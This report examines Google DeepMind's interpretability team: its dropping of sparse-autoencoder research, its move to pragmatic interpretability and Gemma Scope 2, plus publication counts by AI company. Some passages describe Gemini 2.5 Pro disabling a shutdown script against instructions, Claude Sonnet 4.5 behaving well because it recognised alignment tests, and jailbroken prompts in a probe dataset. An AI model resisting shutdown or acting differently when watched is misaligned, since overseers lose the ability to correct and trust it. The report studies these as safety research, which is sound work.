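Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in March 2025, the month Anthropic published its circuit-tracing papers, that research on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was no longer a priority. The team had tried SAEs on a practical safety task, and a much simpler tool had done better. By December, the team had also dropped fully reverse-engineering networks as its main goal and was choosing projects by whether they helped with particular safety problems.

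Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues described the experiment in an online post. Like much of the field, they had put a lot of work into SAEs, but nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to check the latents against. They therefore looked for a task that someone could describe without mentioning interpretability. They reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with something as hard as detecting deception, SAEs should already make something new possible.

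### Harmful requests in disguise

They chose the task of detecting harmful intent. A classifier had to decide, from a chat model's activations as it read a prompt, whether the user wanted help with something harmful. For a harmful request, the correct label was still "harmful" even if a jailbreak got the model to comply. The chat model was Gemma 2 9B, which the first Gemma Scope had covered.

For training, the researchers took harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset and harmless ones from Alpaca. They added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests, including one that asks the model to play a character in a coming-of-age show. They also made some dangerous-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. This produced 4,046 training examples and 1,014 similar ones for validation. They then tested the classifiers on another 3,850 examples, mostly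 from other datasets. These used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

An ordinary linear probe gives each prompt the score $w \cdot x + c$, where $x$ is the activation vector (here from layer 20), $w$ holds the weights and $c$ is a constant. The SAE version uses only a few latents:

$$s = \sum_{i \in S} w_i f_i(x) + c$$

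Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $S$ is a set of $k$ latents, with $k$ between 1 and 50. The researchers chose $S$ either by taking the latents whose average strength differed most between harmful and harmless examples, or by training a probe with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero. Both methods gave similar results.

Smith and colleagues expected the sparse probe to work better than a dense one on unfamiliar prompts. A dense probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. For instance, in an early version of the data, only the harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks and then missed every harmful question. The researchers thought that a probe restricted to a few latents would have to use relevant concepts, such as danger or violence.

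Instead, the linear probe did better on the unfamiliar prompts. The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and validation sets and over 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Single latents did much worse and generally couldn't fit even the training data. With about 20 latents, the sparse probe fitted the training data and did nearly perfectly on similar prompts, but did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones.

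The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because Google DeepMind had trained the chat versions on general text formatted as user prompts, not on real chat replies. Smith and colleagues tried fine-tuning them on chat data and retraining them from scratch. The two methods helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

### What the autoencoder lost

There are two places where an SAE probe can lose information. If $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, the useful part of any linear probe's score splits into

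$$w \cdot x = w \cdot b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,(w \cdot d_i) + w \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$ and $b$ is a constant offset. A sparse probe keeps only $k$ terms of the sum. The last term is the part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so no probe on the latents can use it, however many latents it has.

Smith and colleagues measured this second loss by training a linear probe on the reconstruction. On prompts like the training data, it performed only about 0.002 worse than a probe on the real activations, but on the unfamiliar ones it was 0.048 worse, or 0.039 with the fine-tuned SAEs. These figures are probably differences in AUROC. If so, the probe on the real activations misordered at most one pair of unfamiliar prompts in 1,000, while the probe on the original SAEs' reconstruction misordered about one in 20.

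SAEs did help in one way, since the researchers found the question-mark problem by looking at which latents separated the two collections best. They then cleaned the data, which also removed a cue that could have misled the linear probe, so the comparison somewhat understates what SAEs contributed. But Kantamneni and colleagues had found similar dataset flaws without using SAEs, by reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest.

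One disappointing experiment wouldn't have changed the team's plans, but Smith and colleagues also cited evidence from other groups. Kantamneni's group compared sparse and dense probes on many datasets and found that the sparse ones rarely won, and others reported poor results on steering and on making models forget information. The one exception was an Anthropic study of misuse in biology, which found a slight advantage for SAEs when the classifier used each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. This method added little in the harmful-intent task, perhaps because Gemma already gathers the relevant information at the marker that ends the user's turn.

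### What "deprioritising" covered

"For the moment", the team deprioritised fundamental research to understand and improve SAEs, but it kept SAEs as a tool. It planned more interpretability work of other kinds, including model diffing and studies of reasoning models and of models deliberately trained to deceive. Earlier that year, Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is hiring* (2025) had advertised for a new Applied Interpretability subteam that would use model internals to make models safer in production.

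Smith and colleagues also thought that related methods, including transcoders and crosscoders, were unlikely to transform the field soon and might never do so. Anthropic was building its circuit-tracing programme on a transcoder at the time. Smith and colleagues advised researchers who kept working on SAEs to investigate why SAEs failed at useful tasks instead of pursuing small improvements in reconstruction.

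The same post even includes a new piece of fundamental SAE research, on latents that fire very often and seem to mean nothing. The usual penalty counts the active latents, so it controls how often latents fire on average but not how unevenly. Two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens cost as much as one that fires on 1% and another that fires on 19%. The researchers added a second term, so that the penalty became, in simplified form,

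$$\lambda \sum_i \left(p_i + \frac{p_i^2}{p_0}\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ fires and $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the new term takes over. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the even pair now costs 0.40 and the uneven pair about 0.56 (times $\lambda$). This largely eliminated the overactive latents, at a small cost in accuracy.

### Was it a fair test of SAEs?

Sam Marks, who had worked on a game in which researchers search a model for a hidden goal, objected that the sparse-probe experiment tested a different claim. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, harmful intent might still depend on small amounts of hundreds of them. A probe limited to 20 concepts would then do worse than one that could use the full activations. Marks therefore took the result as evidence about interpretability in general,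 in a setting where he saw little reason to expect interpretability to help.

He also didn't count a linear probe as interpretability if researchers use it only as a classifier and never examine its direction. On that view, the method that won the comparison was ordinary machine learning. He suggested that a fairer test would let a person read the latents and decide which ones the classifier may use, so that human understanding could contribute to the result.

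One of the post's authors, apparently Neel Nanda, who leads the team, answered that the probing result was only one reason for the decision. Several other applications had failed, SAEs had many known faults, and the few successes seemed niche or contrived. He also thought a useful tool should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He could have accepted SAEs performing slightly worse than the best method, but a large gap suggested either that harmful intent wasn't a real concept in the model or that the SAE had failed to find it.

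Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probes, and Smith and colleagues had conceded much of it, writing that they were now less sure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data. But it doesn't explain the reconstruction result. The probe in that test could use everything the SAE preserved and still lost accuracy, so the missing information is a fault of those SAEs.

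The two sides agreed more by the end of the exchange. Another author compared SAEs to clustering algorithms, which can help people form hypotheses about data even if they don't find its true structure. Marks had already been treating SAEs that way, and he accepted that people who had hoped for a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts should now be much less optimistic.

They still disagreed about what interpretability is for. Marks attributed only about 35% of its expected value to finding problems that nobody had anticipated. He put more weight on cases where researchers know about a problem but can't collect data that isolates it. In one of his projects, for example, researchers used SAE latents to stop a classifier from relying on gender, without any examples labelled by gender. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words had since been shown to work well on this task too. Another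 commenter doubted that such cases would often arise if developers put enough effort into their data.

The disagreement is also relevant to OpenAI, whose work on emergent misalignment later in 2025 used SAEs for exploration, much as Google DeepMind still recommended.

### Pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published at the start of December 2025, described a broader change of direction. The team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on whatever would most help advanced AI go well. According to MATS's *Neel Nanda*, Nanda had grown more pessimistic about the ambitious approach since mid-2024, and in a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin he said that its most ambitious version was probably dead.

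Under the new approach, a focused project starts with a goal that would matter for safety, which the team calls a North Star. Researchers usually can't measure progress towards it directly, because it concerns future models, so they choose a proxy task they can measure today. They try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the chain of thought, probing or steering, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail.

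The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had appeared to behave perfectly in existing alignment tests, but largely because it recognised them as tests. The North Star is a model that behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, and the proxy task is to suppress this recognition in a current model. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for the recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. They had made the best vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In 2024, Google DeepMind's researchers would have expected SAEs to make this kind of steering easier, and they took the result as further support for their decision to give SAEs lower priority.

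In one of their own investigations, the researchers didn't examine the model's internals at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems in an environment that would shut it down if it asked for the next problem. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Its chain of thought suggested that this apparent self-preservation came from confusion over two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to permit the shutdown. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied, so they ended the investigation there. The explanation may not hold for other models, since Palisade Research later found that some Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification.

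The team allows exploratory projects to start without a proxy task, but researchers should set a time limit (the team aims for two weeks) and then look for a way to test what they have found. In one such project, two researchers supervised by the team noticed that a reasoning model and its base model differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back to check its work. They guessed that the base model could already backtrack but was bad at recognizing when to. To test this, they had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when it should backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's advantage.

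The team blamed its slow progress in 2024 partly on the lack of such tests. It had judged SAEs by how accurately they reconstructed activations for a given number of active latents. Perfect reconstruction would have been very useful, but nobody knew how much a somewhat lower error would help. The team judged that it had learned little in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs would give a readable description of any activation.

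A proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that catches only models that write "I should lie now" would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss models that lie without writing so. The team therefore tells researchers to keep checking whether the proxy still tracks the real goal, and to replace it if it doesn't.

### A wider definition of the job

The team said openly that this is broader than mechanistic interpretability. It sorts research by whether it looks inside the model and whether it aims to explain behaviour:

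| | To explain behaviour | For other purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Using the model's internals | mechanistic interpretability, such as tracing a circuit | "model internals", such as steering against test awareness |
| Without the model's internals | black-box interpretability, such as reading the chain of thought | standard machine learning |

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to work only on understanding models by examining their internals. It now counts work as interpretability if it either aims to understand a model or uses the model's internals. This definition is even wider than OpenAI's, which covers only methods that help people understand an output. A comparison of the companies needs to allow for this, since the shutdown investigation counts as interpretability for Google DeepMind but wouldn't under a definition that requires examining a model's internals.

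The team replied "Maybe? In a strictly technical sense yes" to the question of whether it was simply giving up. It no longer aimed for complete reverse-engineering, but didn't think safety required that. It also denied changing course to prove its value to Google.

### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao of OpenAI published the best-known reply, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), within a week. He defended the attempt to understand networks fully, speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's interpretability team.

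Gao's first argument is that some hypotheses are hard to tell apart from a model's behaviour alone, since a scheming model might act just like an honest one. He compared behavioural experiments to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a little confusing information, and mechanistic understanding to using a real debugger, which quickly exposes wrong assumptions. His second argument is that someone who knows why a safety method works has a better chance of predicting when it will stop working on future models. Gao thought that many pragmatic methods would certainly fail at some point.

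Gao also disputed the idea that ambitious research has no good way to measure progress. One possible test, much like the one OpenAI used on GPT-2's neurons in 2023, replaces a model's activations with ones simulated from written explanations. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones, but Gao took this to mean only that there was plenty of room to improve.

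Gao compared two circuits as evidence of progress. In 2022, researchers identified a circuit of over two dozen attention heads that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences like the one about Mary, John and the drink. That circuit has more than 1,500 channels (64 per head), and the explanation didn't cover the MLPs. OpenAI's sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao conceded that the comparison is imperfect, because only the earlier researchers had to explain an existing model. He thought that an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1, from 2018, was within reach, and that researchers would learn from it how to build the next one.

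One commenter on Gao's post argued that full understanding is impossible because a model contains too much detail about the world for one person to hold. The commenter said the goal could be more modest, such as giving better-supported answers to specific questions about a model, but didn't see how that would differ from the pragmatic approach. Another commenter favoured the ambitious approach because models may learn to evade pragmatic tools once developers optimise against those tools, and a deeper understanding might be harder to evade.

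Other researchers objected to pragmatism. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post pointed out that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted what their theories would be good for. The team admitted that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and said its members disagreed about how much of it to do. It argued only that too many researchers already preferred that kind of work. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that interpretability methods need more resources than black-box ones but have to compete with them on the same tasks, so the research that survives may be whatever scores well, whether or not it explains anything. The Google DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a model's hidden goal or predict how a small change to a prompt will alter its behaviour.

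*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) argues that each camp is right about something important and misses something else. The camps are also closer than their slogans suggest. Gao wants rigorous measurements, and Google DeepMind's team would welcome a complicated method from the ambitious side if it worked on a task that mattered. They disagree about how long to wait for such a method. In late 2025 the pragmatic side had the better results on large models, including the Sonnet 4.5 case. But neither those results nor circuits in models as small as OpenAI's can resolve Gao's worry about future models.

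### Gemma Scope 2

Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a very large collection of SAEs, on 19 December, the same month as the team's pragmatic manifesto. The team had said nine months earlier that it would step back from SAE research. All six people who wrote the accompanying technical paper had also co-written the March post.

The new collection covers Gemma 3, a family of open models in five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each with a base and a chat version. The first Gemma Scope covered only some layers of its largest model. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (2025), Google DeepMind publicly released SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all ten Gemma 3 models. The largest SAEs have about a million latents.

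McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, gave their reason as a surge of research that used SAEs to study how models work and to trace circuits. They designed much of the release for that purpose. For example, many of the transcoders have a "skip" connection:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

Here $x$ is the input to an MLP, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction of its output, and $f$ holds the strengths of the sparse latents. Part of what an MLP does is approximately linear in its input. The last term handles that part, so the latents only have to account for the rest.

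They also trained cross-layer transcoders, like those Anthropic had used on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but only for the two smallest model sizes. Doubling the number of layers in a model roughly quadruples the number of parameters in its transcoder. The researchers adapted Gao's code for sparse calculations to keep the computation manageable.

McDougall and colleagues applied several of the lessons from March in the release. They fine-tuned the chat models' SAEs on the models' own replies and added a penalty on latents that fire too often. They also used a training method called Matryoshka, in which smaller groups of latents must reconstruct the activations on their own. This reduces cases like the latent for words beginning with "e" that doesn't fire on "elephant". For some SAEs, they added a final round of training that penalised changes in the language model's predictions as well as reconstruction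 error.

Whether this contradicts the March decision depends on what counts as fundamental research. Most of the work applied known designs at scale for other people to use, and the announcement repeated that research on tools like SAEs was no longer a priority. But the researchers also invented a new way to start training multi-layer models, by picking latents from the single-layer SAEs and skipping any that duplicated an earlier choice. The team had evidently reduced its SAE research without ending it. The technical paper is dated 16 September 2025, so the team probably did much of the work well before publishing its pragmatic manifesto.

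### Training Gemini 3 Flash to have better values

In 2026 the group published a series of informal updates as the Language Model Interpretability team. The name predates the change of direction, since it appeared in AXRP (2023), an AI safety podcast, when Nanda was about to join.

The second update described simple AI agents that look for differences in behaviour between two models. The next two traced many of Gemini's safety-relevant properties to supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training in which a model imitates example answers. They also examined whether filtering those examples could change the properties.

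In the fifth, Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), the researchers tried to give Gemini 3 Flash good values that would hold in unfamiliar situations. They wrote a short list of desirable traits and used it to generate documents that described Gemini as having the traits and example conversations in which the model displayed them. They trained the model on the documents in an extra stage before chat training.

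Training on the conversations worked well. They were all single exchanges about difficult advice, but the model's behaviour also improved in long conversations with a user whose delusions were worsening, and in tasks where it used tools and faced conflicting goals. The documents were harder to use. Models trained on them could recite the traits but did not reliably act on them, and for weeks this stage brought no benefit and often damaged the model's other abilities.

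They also found that a model can learn an unwanted habit from examples that each look sensible. One early dataset contained many conversations in which the model asked a user to clarify a vague request. The trained model then asked for clarification of everything, including "What is 1+1?". The team built an automated check for patterns that appear too often across a dataset. In one trial, removing examples that opened by validating the user's emotions reduced such openings from 26% to 20% of cases, but the trained model was no less likely to confirm a user's delusions.

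This is useful safety research, but it uses training data and behavioural tests rather than analysis of Gemini's activations. It belongs in the bottom-right cell of the team's table, with standard machine learning. The series covers "interpretability and adjacent areas", so an update isn't necessarily interpretability research just because the interpretability team wrote it.

### A change of direction, with the same team leader

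Nothing in the public record suggests that Nanda has stopped leading the team. The team is part of the AGI Safety and Alignment Team under Rohin Shah, another author of the March 2025 post. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) advertised recruitment across all of that larger team's areas of work. In a message in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026), Demis Hassabis hands the daily running of Google DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu and becomes its chair. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported the change in August, too recently for it to have had a visible effect on interpretability research.

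The team's output doesn't seem to have fallen after March 2025. It released a larger collection of SAEs than before, set out a new research programme and published at least five updates in 2026, although a growing share of its work appeared as informal posts instead of papers. The subject matter changed much more. The team's main interpretability publications in mid-2024 were about building better SAEs, whereas the 2026 updates are mostly about how Gemini behaves and which stage of training causes that behaviour. This change suits the priorities of the team's parent group. Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the group now focuses more on "landing things in production".

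Work on model internals also continued. In 2026 Nanda shared a variant of Anthropic's Jacobian lens that gives clearer results in early layers, and a set of 3,356 questions for testing tools that translate activations into words. It is unclear how much of this is Google DeepMind's own output, because Nanda also supervises outside researchers through MATS, where he has about 50 alumni, according to his profile.

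## Who publishes more, and whose work is easier to see?

Anthropic publishes the most interpretability research of the three companies under most counting rules, and its work is also the easiest to find. Google DeepMind leads in counts of all AI safety papers at academic conferences. OpenAI has published the least interpretability research since mid-2024, although how far it trails Google DeepMind depends a lot on what counts as a publication and as interpretability.

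### What the existing counts measure

The most relevant count comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the three companies' papers on safe AI development from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if a company had put it on its website or if the first author gave the company as an affiliation. They read through the companies' websites and searched a preprint server for titles containing certain safety-related terms, and assigned each paper to the single best-fitting category. Of the 80 papers, 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the second-largest category after improving human feedback (31).

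IAPS's *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* attributes 12 of 17 interpretability papers to Anthropic, although the category has 19. The 17 is probably left over from an earlier version. Delaney and colleagues corrected the study in September 2024 because errors in their code had excluded some relevant papers, and the IAPS web page for the study still describes 61 papers instead of 80. If the correction only added papers to the category, Anthropic had 12 to 14 of the 19, or 63% to 74%.

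The study probably understates Google DeepMind's share. Commenting on a LessWrong post that shared the study, *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind said the study missed about half of his company's mechanistic interpretability output. He listed three missing papers, including those introducing Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders. He also named two blog posts that he considered as good as Anthropic's Circuits Updates, collections of short research notes that the study had counted. Because the study had defined its human-feedback category loosely, he suggested two more papers that would qualify under a looser definition of mechanistic interpretability.

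Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing papers had neither the right words in their titles nor a link on the company's website. He didn't want to add them afterwards because that would treat the companies inconsistently. The Circuits Updates were in the dataset because Anthropic's website called them papers, and he preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper. That is consistent in one sense, but it gives a higher count to a company that uses the word "paper" more loosely.

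The corrections reduce Anthropic's lead but don't clearly eliminate it. If Anthropic had 12 papers, adding Conmy's three papers lowers its share from 63% to 55%, and adding all seven of his items lowers it to 46%. The count ends two months after OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, so it provides a baseline for each company but can't show whether OpenAI's output declined afterwards.

A newer count runs to 2026 but covers AI safety as a whole. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 2,328 as safety papers, including 657 on interpretability, the largest subject. Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

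Those company totals cover all safety subjects, including red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), so they don't show which company published the most interpretability papers. A paper also counts fully toward a company's total when only one of its employees is listed among many university authors. Google DeepMind led only 42 of its 107 papers.

The larger problem for this comparison is that much of the relevant work never appears at conferences. The researchers call it an important limitation that their count leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts. This probably understates Anthropic's output the most, since it published its circuit-tracing papers, the best-known interpretability work of 2025, in its own online journal.

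*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) divides the credit for each paper among its authors' employers, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure, Google DeepMind published 969 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, OpenAI 64 and Anthropic 62. But the Google DeepMind figure includes the rest of Google, and most of these papers have nothing to do with safety, let alone interpretability. The sources also differed by company. The main database had no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues took papers and research blog posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not from Google DeepMind's.

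The counting rule can determine whether a company gets any credit for a paper. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* has 41 authors, six of them from OpenAI. It counts as one OpenAI paper if any OpenAI affiliation is enough, as about 0.15 of a paper (6/41) if authors share the credit equally, and as zero if only the first author's affiliation counts.

### Interpretability publications since July 2024

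The table below counts interpretability publications by company for the whole period since OpenAI's losses, which none of the earlier counts does. The number before the plus sign is for full papers, meaning long, self-contained studies. The number after it is for shorter pieces, including preliminary notes, collections of updates, tools and forum posts. A publication counts towards a company's total if its lead authors worked there or the company published it as its own. The table excludes summaries of papers already counted and joint projects with outside organisations, such as OpenAI's 2026 work with Goodfire.

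| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 0 + 6 | 0 + 0 | 2 + 0 |
| January–June 2025 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 0 | 0 + 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 2 + 11 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 1 |
| 2026 | 3 + 3 | 0 + 0 | 0 + at least 5 |
| Total | 7 + 24 | 3 + 2 | 3 + at least 7 |

The Anthropic column covers everything in RSS Parrot's copy of the team's feed up to 28 July 2026. The columns for the other two companies run to 5 December 2026, and their figures are minimums because they come from searches for individual publications rather than a complete feed. The 2026 row isn't split into halves because Google DeepMind's updates are hard to date precisely. Five of Anthropic's six 2026 items appeared by the end of June.

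Anthropic's seven papers cover circuit tracing (two papers), introspection, a counting task, emotion concepts, natural language autoencoders and the global workspace. OpenAI's three cover emergent misalignment, weight-sparse transformers and, in an earlier paper by Henk Tillman and Dan Mossing, linear probes. Google DeepMind's are the JumpReLU paper and the reports on the two Gemma Scope releases.

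Google DeepMind's paper count is probably the furthest below the true figure. The company led 42 safety papers at the three conferences between 2019 and 2026, and interpretability was the most common subject there. So its tie with OpenAI at three papers each isn't good evidence that the two companies published the same amount.

Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is harder to attribute to incomplete data. The two companies would be level in full papers only if the searches had missed four OpenAI papers and Anthropic had published none after July 2026. The gap in shorter pieces is larger but less informative, because it depends on what each company chooses to publish.

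OpenAI may have continued its interpretability work in the second half of 2024, although it had just lost several of its researchers and has no publications in the table for those months. Anthropic published no full papers in the same period either, only three preliminary notes and three collections of small updates. OpenAI had no blog for small results until December 2025, so a team doing the same kind of work there could easily have looked inactive.

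OpenAI had such a blog by 2026, so the empty cell for 2026 is stronger evidence of a fall in output than the empty cell for late 2024. It still isn't conclusive, because the searches may have missed some posts, and the joint work with Goodfire shows that at least some interpretability research continued.

Counts this small also change a lot from one half-year to the next. Anthropic's feed went from 13 items in the second half of 2025 to 5 in the first half of 2026, but the number of full papers stayed at two. The feed also had a gap of more than three months, from 19 December 2025 to 2 April 2026, with no sign that Anthropic had given up on interpretability.

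### How the ranking changes with the rule

If every item counts equally, Anthropic published the most, with 31 items compared with at least 10 for Google DeepMind and 5 for OpenAI. Twelve of Anthropic's 31 are Circuits Updates. Without them, its total is 19, which is still the highest but much closer to Google DeepMind's.

A count could instead treat each subject in an update separately. The July 2024 edition covers five, including feature sensitivity and "dark matter", and the next two cover two each. Splitting them up would raise Anthropic's total for that half-year from 6 to 12 for the same amount of research. Four standalone studies from July and August 2025 are also borderline: the one on attention, two on toy models and one on a new kind of transcoder. Counting those as full papers would raise Anthropic's total from 7 to 11.

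Google DeepMind's position depends more on how broadly interpretability is defined. Its interpretability team published at least five updates in 2026, but much of that series is about how Gemini behaves and which training data causes the behaviour. Excluding the updates because of their subject lowers the company's total to about five, the same as OpenAI's. Google DeepMind would count many of them, because it defines interpretability more broadly.

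Counting fellowship projects would mostly raise the totals for Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Persona Vectors*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, isn't in the feed and would become Anthropic's eighth full paper. The total for shorter pieces already includes some fellowship work, such as a sparse autoencoder study in the June 2026 update that Anthropic labels as a fellows' project. Counting only work whose lead authors were employed by the lab would exclude that study.

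The effect on Google DeepMind could be larger, because Neel Nanda, the team's leader, has supervised so many MATS fellows, but it is hard to calculate. In the conference count, MATS led 48 safety papers, more than any company, because the researchers treated fellowship programmes as the organisations behind their fellows' work. Google DeepMind shouldn't get credit for all of those papers, since many had mentors from outside the company, but giving it none would leave out Nanda's supervision, which is a large part of what he does for the field.

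Counting chain-of-thought work would help OpenAI most in relative terms, because one more publication raises its total by 20%, compared with about 3% for Anthropic. But OpenAI would need at least four chain-of-thought papers to match Anthropic's seven full papers, and more if Anthropic's own work on written reasoning counted too. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* wouldn't count toward OpenAI's total under the table's rule, because its first author wasn't at OpenAI. The broader definition could therefore make OpenAI's record look much stronger, but probably wouldn't put it first.

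Anthropic publishes more than OpenAI under any reasonable way of counting, but either OpenAI or Google DeepMind could be second. If only full papers count, Google DeepMind is more likely to be second because of its conference record.

### Where each company publishes

Anthropic has the most visible outlet in the field, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a website devoted almost entirely to interpretability. Its researchers started the site in 2021, after Distill, an online journal known for its interactive articles, had stopped accepting work. They thought readers would understand interpretability results better if they could explore the diagrams themselves, and they published videos and exercises along with the articles. Distill's series on circuits, which OpenAI employees began and which included *Zoom In*, inspired the site.

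Anthropic's output is easy to follow because its interpretability team has a single site. Between the end of July 2024 and late July 2026, the site's feed had a little more than one new item a month. The team also publishes results that it never expects to turn into papers, so readers see work at different stages. But a count based on that site alone would miss some of Anthropic's interpretability work, because some of it appears first on a separate alignment site. The feed links to only two pieces there, one on automated auditing and one on models trained to answer questions about their own activations.

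OpenAI presents its long papers on its main website, with summaries for general readers, and puts shorter pieces on its *Alignment Research Blog*. It describes the blog's contents as "informal updates from the OpenAI team", and interpretability is only one of the subjects covered. The blog's front page featured no interpretability in November 2026, so someone who checked it that month could easily have concluded that OpenAI did none, even though it had published two interpretability pieces there a year earlier.

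Google DeepMind's team explains much of its thinking in forum posts, including its decision to give sparse autoencoders lower priority and the pragmatic approach that followed. Safety researchers read these forums and argue with the team in the comments, as Sam Marks did about the sparse-probe experiment. General readers are much less likely to see the posts, and no single site collects them the way Anthropic's journal collects that company's work.

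Google DeepMind is more visible through its tools. Because Gemma Scope is free to download, other researchers can base their own studies on it and cite it. A count of the company's publications leaves out those studies because other people wrote them. In the table, a widely used tool also counts for no more than a forum post that nobody followed up.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also released tools, but not the internals of their main commercial models. Researchers can study OpenAI's published sparse models or use Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools on open models from other companies. All three companies' work appears in the newsletters of Neuronpedia, a website where users can explore the features inside models. In one 2026 issue, Neuronpedia featured Gemma Scope 2 and announced new collaborations with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A later issue covered circuit tracing and weight-sparse transformers.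 OpenAI has contributed to the shared tools, but less than Google DeepMind has.

Anthropic's demonstrations are more memorable to the general public. A version of Claude that identified itself as the Golden Gate Bridge is easier to describe in a newspaper than a circuit with nine connections. Anthropic's chief executive has also written an essay about why interpretability matters, and two prominent neuroscientists published a commentary on the company's paper about a global workspace. OpenAI's sparse models got some coverage, including an article in MIT Technology Review, but many of the 2024 stories about OpenAI's safety research were about people leaving, so a casual reader might know more about the departures than about the remaining researchers' findings.

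OpenAI does much better on citations, a measure of visibility among researchers. Strauss and colleagues found that its generative-AI papers averaged 278 citations each, compared with 131 for Anthropic's and 72 for Google DeepMind's. The OpenAI figure is an underestimate because the dataset includes an early version of its paper on training models to follow instructions, but not the roughly 13,000 citations of the final version. Adding them would raise OpenAI's average to about 480. But that paper isn't about interpretability, and the averages cover all of the companies' generative-AI research up to March 2025. Since OpenAI's papers are widely cited, its interpretability work is less visible mainly because there is less of it.

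### What the companies don't publish

Publication counts miss research that stays inside the companies. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons why a company might not publish safety research. A result that makes a model safer can also make it more capable, so publishing it would help competitors. Some findings could help people get around a model's safeguards, or have implications for national security. Researchers also sometimes don't want to spend the time it takes to write a paper.

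They thought that mechanistic interpretability was relatively unproblematic to publish, especially compared with research on defending models against attacks. Publishing it also helps the company attract technical staff if the results are impressive. But they pointed out a commercial reason for secrecy, which is that a better understanding of models could help developers design more useful ones. The balance between these considerations probably depends on the project. A circuit for closing quotation marks reveals little that competitors could use, but a method that shows why one training run worked better than another might be worth keeping private.

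The best-documented concern about publication restrictions involves Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues found that public generative-AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, particularly steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite an April 2025 Financial Times article by Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris, which reported that the company was slowing its research releases to keep its competitive edge. They also offer the explanation that Google DeepMind had changed from a pure research laboratory into one responsible for a product, Gemini.

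Some of the drop in Google DeepMind's publications may have causes that aren't specific to the company. Publications also fell noticeably at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, and the universities have no commercial model like Gemini to protect. Whatever affected them, whether a real decline or a weakness in the database, could also account for part of Google DeepMind's fall.

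It is also unclear whether the restrictions affected interpretability. In March 2025 the Google DeepMind team published a detailed account of a failed experiment, and it later released a new research strategy and a very large set of tools, which suggests it had considerable freedom to publish. But outsiders can't see what the company held back, and research on Gemini's internals would be more sensitive than research on an open Gemma model. The reported restrictions are a good reason not to treat Google DeepMind's output as a measure of its effort, but they don't show how much interpretability research went unpublished.

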